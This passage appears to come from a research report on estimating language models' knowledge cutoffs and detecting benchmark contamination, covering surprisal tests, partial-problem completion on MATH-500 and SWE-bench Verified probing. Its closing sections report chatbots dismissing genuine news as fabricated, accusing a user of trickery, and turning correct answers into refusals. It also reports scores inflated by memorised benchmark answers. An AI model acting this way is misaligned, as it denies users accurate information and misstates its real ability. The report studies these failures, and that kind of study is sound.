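At 16 bits, a tester would conclude that the model had no clear hindsight, although its effective cutoff stayed within a month of the others. The difference came from its answers when the date was hidden, and Jia does not identify the cause. Reasoning settings caused a different problem. When asked to date the hidden snapshots, Kimi-K2.6 used all 16,384 allowed tokens without answering in 256 of 258 cases. Someone testing a commercial service may not know these settings or when the provider changes them.

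### A model with a known cutoff

Checking whether surprisal can locate a cutoff requires a model whose cutoff is already known. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

They then measured its surprisal on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". To compare texts of different lengths, they divided each description's surprisal by its size in bytes. Average surprisal rose for events after 1930, with the most pronounced rise in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A tester who estimated the cutoff from the steepest increase would place it decades too late.

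Part of the delay may be due to leaks, because the filter that Levine and colleagues used to remove later text was imperfect. When asked about the American president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and several New Deal laws. It also knew some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This knowledge would lower its surprisal for events in the 1930s and 1940s.

Even without leaks, the change might have been gradual. Many people and institutions in the news in the 1930s were already familiar in the 1920s, while later decades brought new technologies and words. Llama's recall of share prices ended much more abruptly, probably because a model can't work out a company's daily price movement from background knowledge.

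Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of training. Subtracting the twin's surprisal from talkie's for each description would remove much of the effect of difficult wording, as a reference model does in membership inference. Their published chart shows talkie's surprisal without this correction.

### Completing part of a benchmark problem

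Verbatim recall can give stronger evidence about particular texts. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models for it on MATH-500. They gave each model the first part of a problem and let it continue with its most likely tokens. After "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original problem, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different problem.

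The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks appeared after Qwen2.5's release. If the Qwen models were just good at predicting how maths problems end, they should have completed some of these problems too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can rarely solve a problem when part of the question is missing, so this is strong evidence that the problems and their answers, or close variants, were in the Qwen model's training data.

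Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports it for Qwen3-8B but not for Llama or OLMo models. In a similar test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B scored 60.0% on MATH-500 but 3.3% on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues ran the test to explain why reinforcement learning had improved Qwen2.5 models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped the models recall answers they had already memorized. The new problems were long calculations and used a different scoring rule, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the evidence from the completion test.

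*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) challenges how people use this test, but not the claim that Qwen2.5 is contaminated. Anand tested seven open models on MATH-500 and on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. No model exactly completed an AIME problem after seeing 60% of it, but after seeing 80%, models did so in 8.6% of attempts. The rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than every model tested. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and sometimes that was all the model had to supply.

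Looser scoring causes more false alarms. Many testers use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording the completion reproduces in order. With 60% of each problem shown and a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75, the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems that had eight words or fewer left, but on 5.5% of those that had at least 25 words left. Stock phrases shared between problems explained about a fifth of all flags. More often, the first part of a problem largely determined its ending.

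Comparing models on the same problem removes many of these false alarms. Anand counted a completion as specific to a model only if models from other families usually failed to produce something similar. This reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to no more than 1.6% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. The evidence against Qwen2.5 therefore remains after the correction, but the raw figures would also have led a tester to flag several other models without good reason.

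The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems in the earlier study. The new model completed only 2.6%. It may still benefit from what the original model learned, although Anand notes that this is unproven. CoDeC may be better suited to such cases because it doesn't require a model to reproduce anything. Its survey of released models also gave some of them high scores on MATH-500.

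### Recalling the fixes in a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, a model must fix a reported problem and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on it. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For instance, some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

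GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software project Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description and the official fix, and used a separate model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes.

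The published examples differ in strength as evidence. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and gave the new validation rule that formed the fix, which would be very hard to guess. GPT-5.2 received a phrase saying that the software shouldn't query its database when the username is missing, which almost reveals the fix. But it also included a check for a missing password, which the phrase didn't mention. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix removed those lines. They were already in the project's public code before the fix, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

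OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could reproduce, so the examples can't show how much contamination raised any model's score. Results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, give the conclusion some support, because the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. This doesn't contradict the evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. The broken tasks do make unexpected successes on SWE-bench Pro harder to interpret, because some of their tests accept incomplete solutions, so a model might pass without knowing or solving anything unusual.

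### Disbelief in recent events

Chatbots sometimes deny events that happened after their training. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity attributed such reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

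The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its denial is consistent with a gap in its knowledge. But the cutoff can't fully explain the denial. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes how journalism researchers repeated the question two days after the capture, when ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the system had failed to search the first time. A tester who wants to measure what a model learned in training therefore has to turn web search off.

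Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 without internet access and couldn't get it to accept that the year was 2025. Its pretraining data went only up to 2024, and it accused Karpathy of trickery until it could look up the date.

Search results don't always remove the disbelief. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes summaries of the model's reasoning from February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model reasoned that the news it had found suggested "alternate reality or satire", but it still gave the correct name. On another question, it supposed that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. A tester who read only the final answers would have seen no disbelief.

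Disbelief suggests a gap in knowledge because a model has little reason to deny an event it learned about in training. Without that knowledge, it has only older facts to go on, and these may contradict the news. But developers also want models to resist false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The same caution can lead a model to reject true news that it can't check. One reader of the Gemini post suggested that Gemini's suspicion might be a side effect of training against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), but nobody in the discussion had evidence for this.

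Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how often this caution leads models to reject genuine news. They first confirmed that five models knew nothing about a sample of events from the study period. They then showed the models news passages and asked whether each was fabricated. The models labeled nearly half of the genuine passages as fabricated. They also gave that label to fabricated articles, so it didn't reliably distinguish false events from real ones.

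Instructions affect these reactions too, as they did in the experiments with false statements. In *FutureBench* (2026), models answered questions about events after their cutoffs using a passage that was either true or false. Without a passage, they answered no more than 10% correctly. When the prompt asked Claude 3.7 to verify the information, it accepted fewer false answers, but its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, and 290 correct answers became refusals. GPT-5.1 accepted more than 91% of the false answers whether or not it was asked to verify the information.

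To find out whether a model rejects a report because it doesn't know about the event, a tester can present three kinds of report in the same style: true events from well before the cutoff, true events from after it, and invented events. If the model accepts the older events but rejects the newer ones about as often as the invented ones, it probably doesn't know about the newer ones. If it also rejects many of the older events, the wording of the request or a general suspicion of news reports is a more likely cause.
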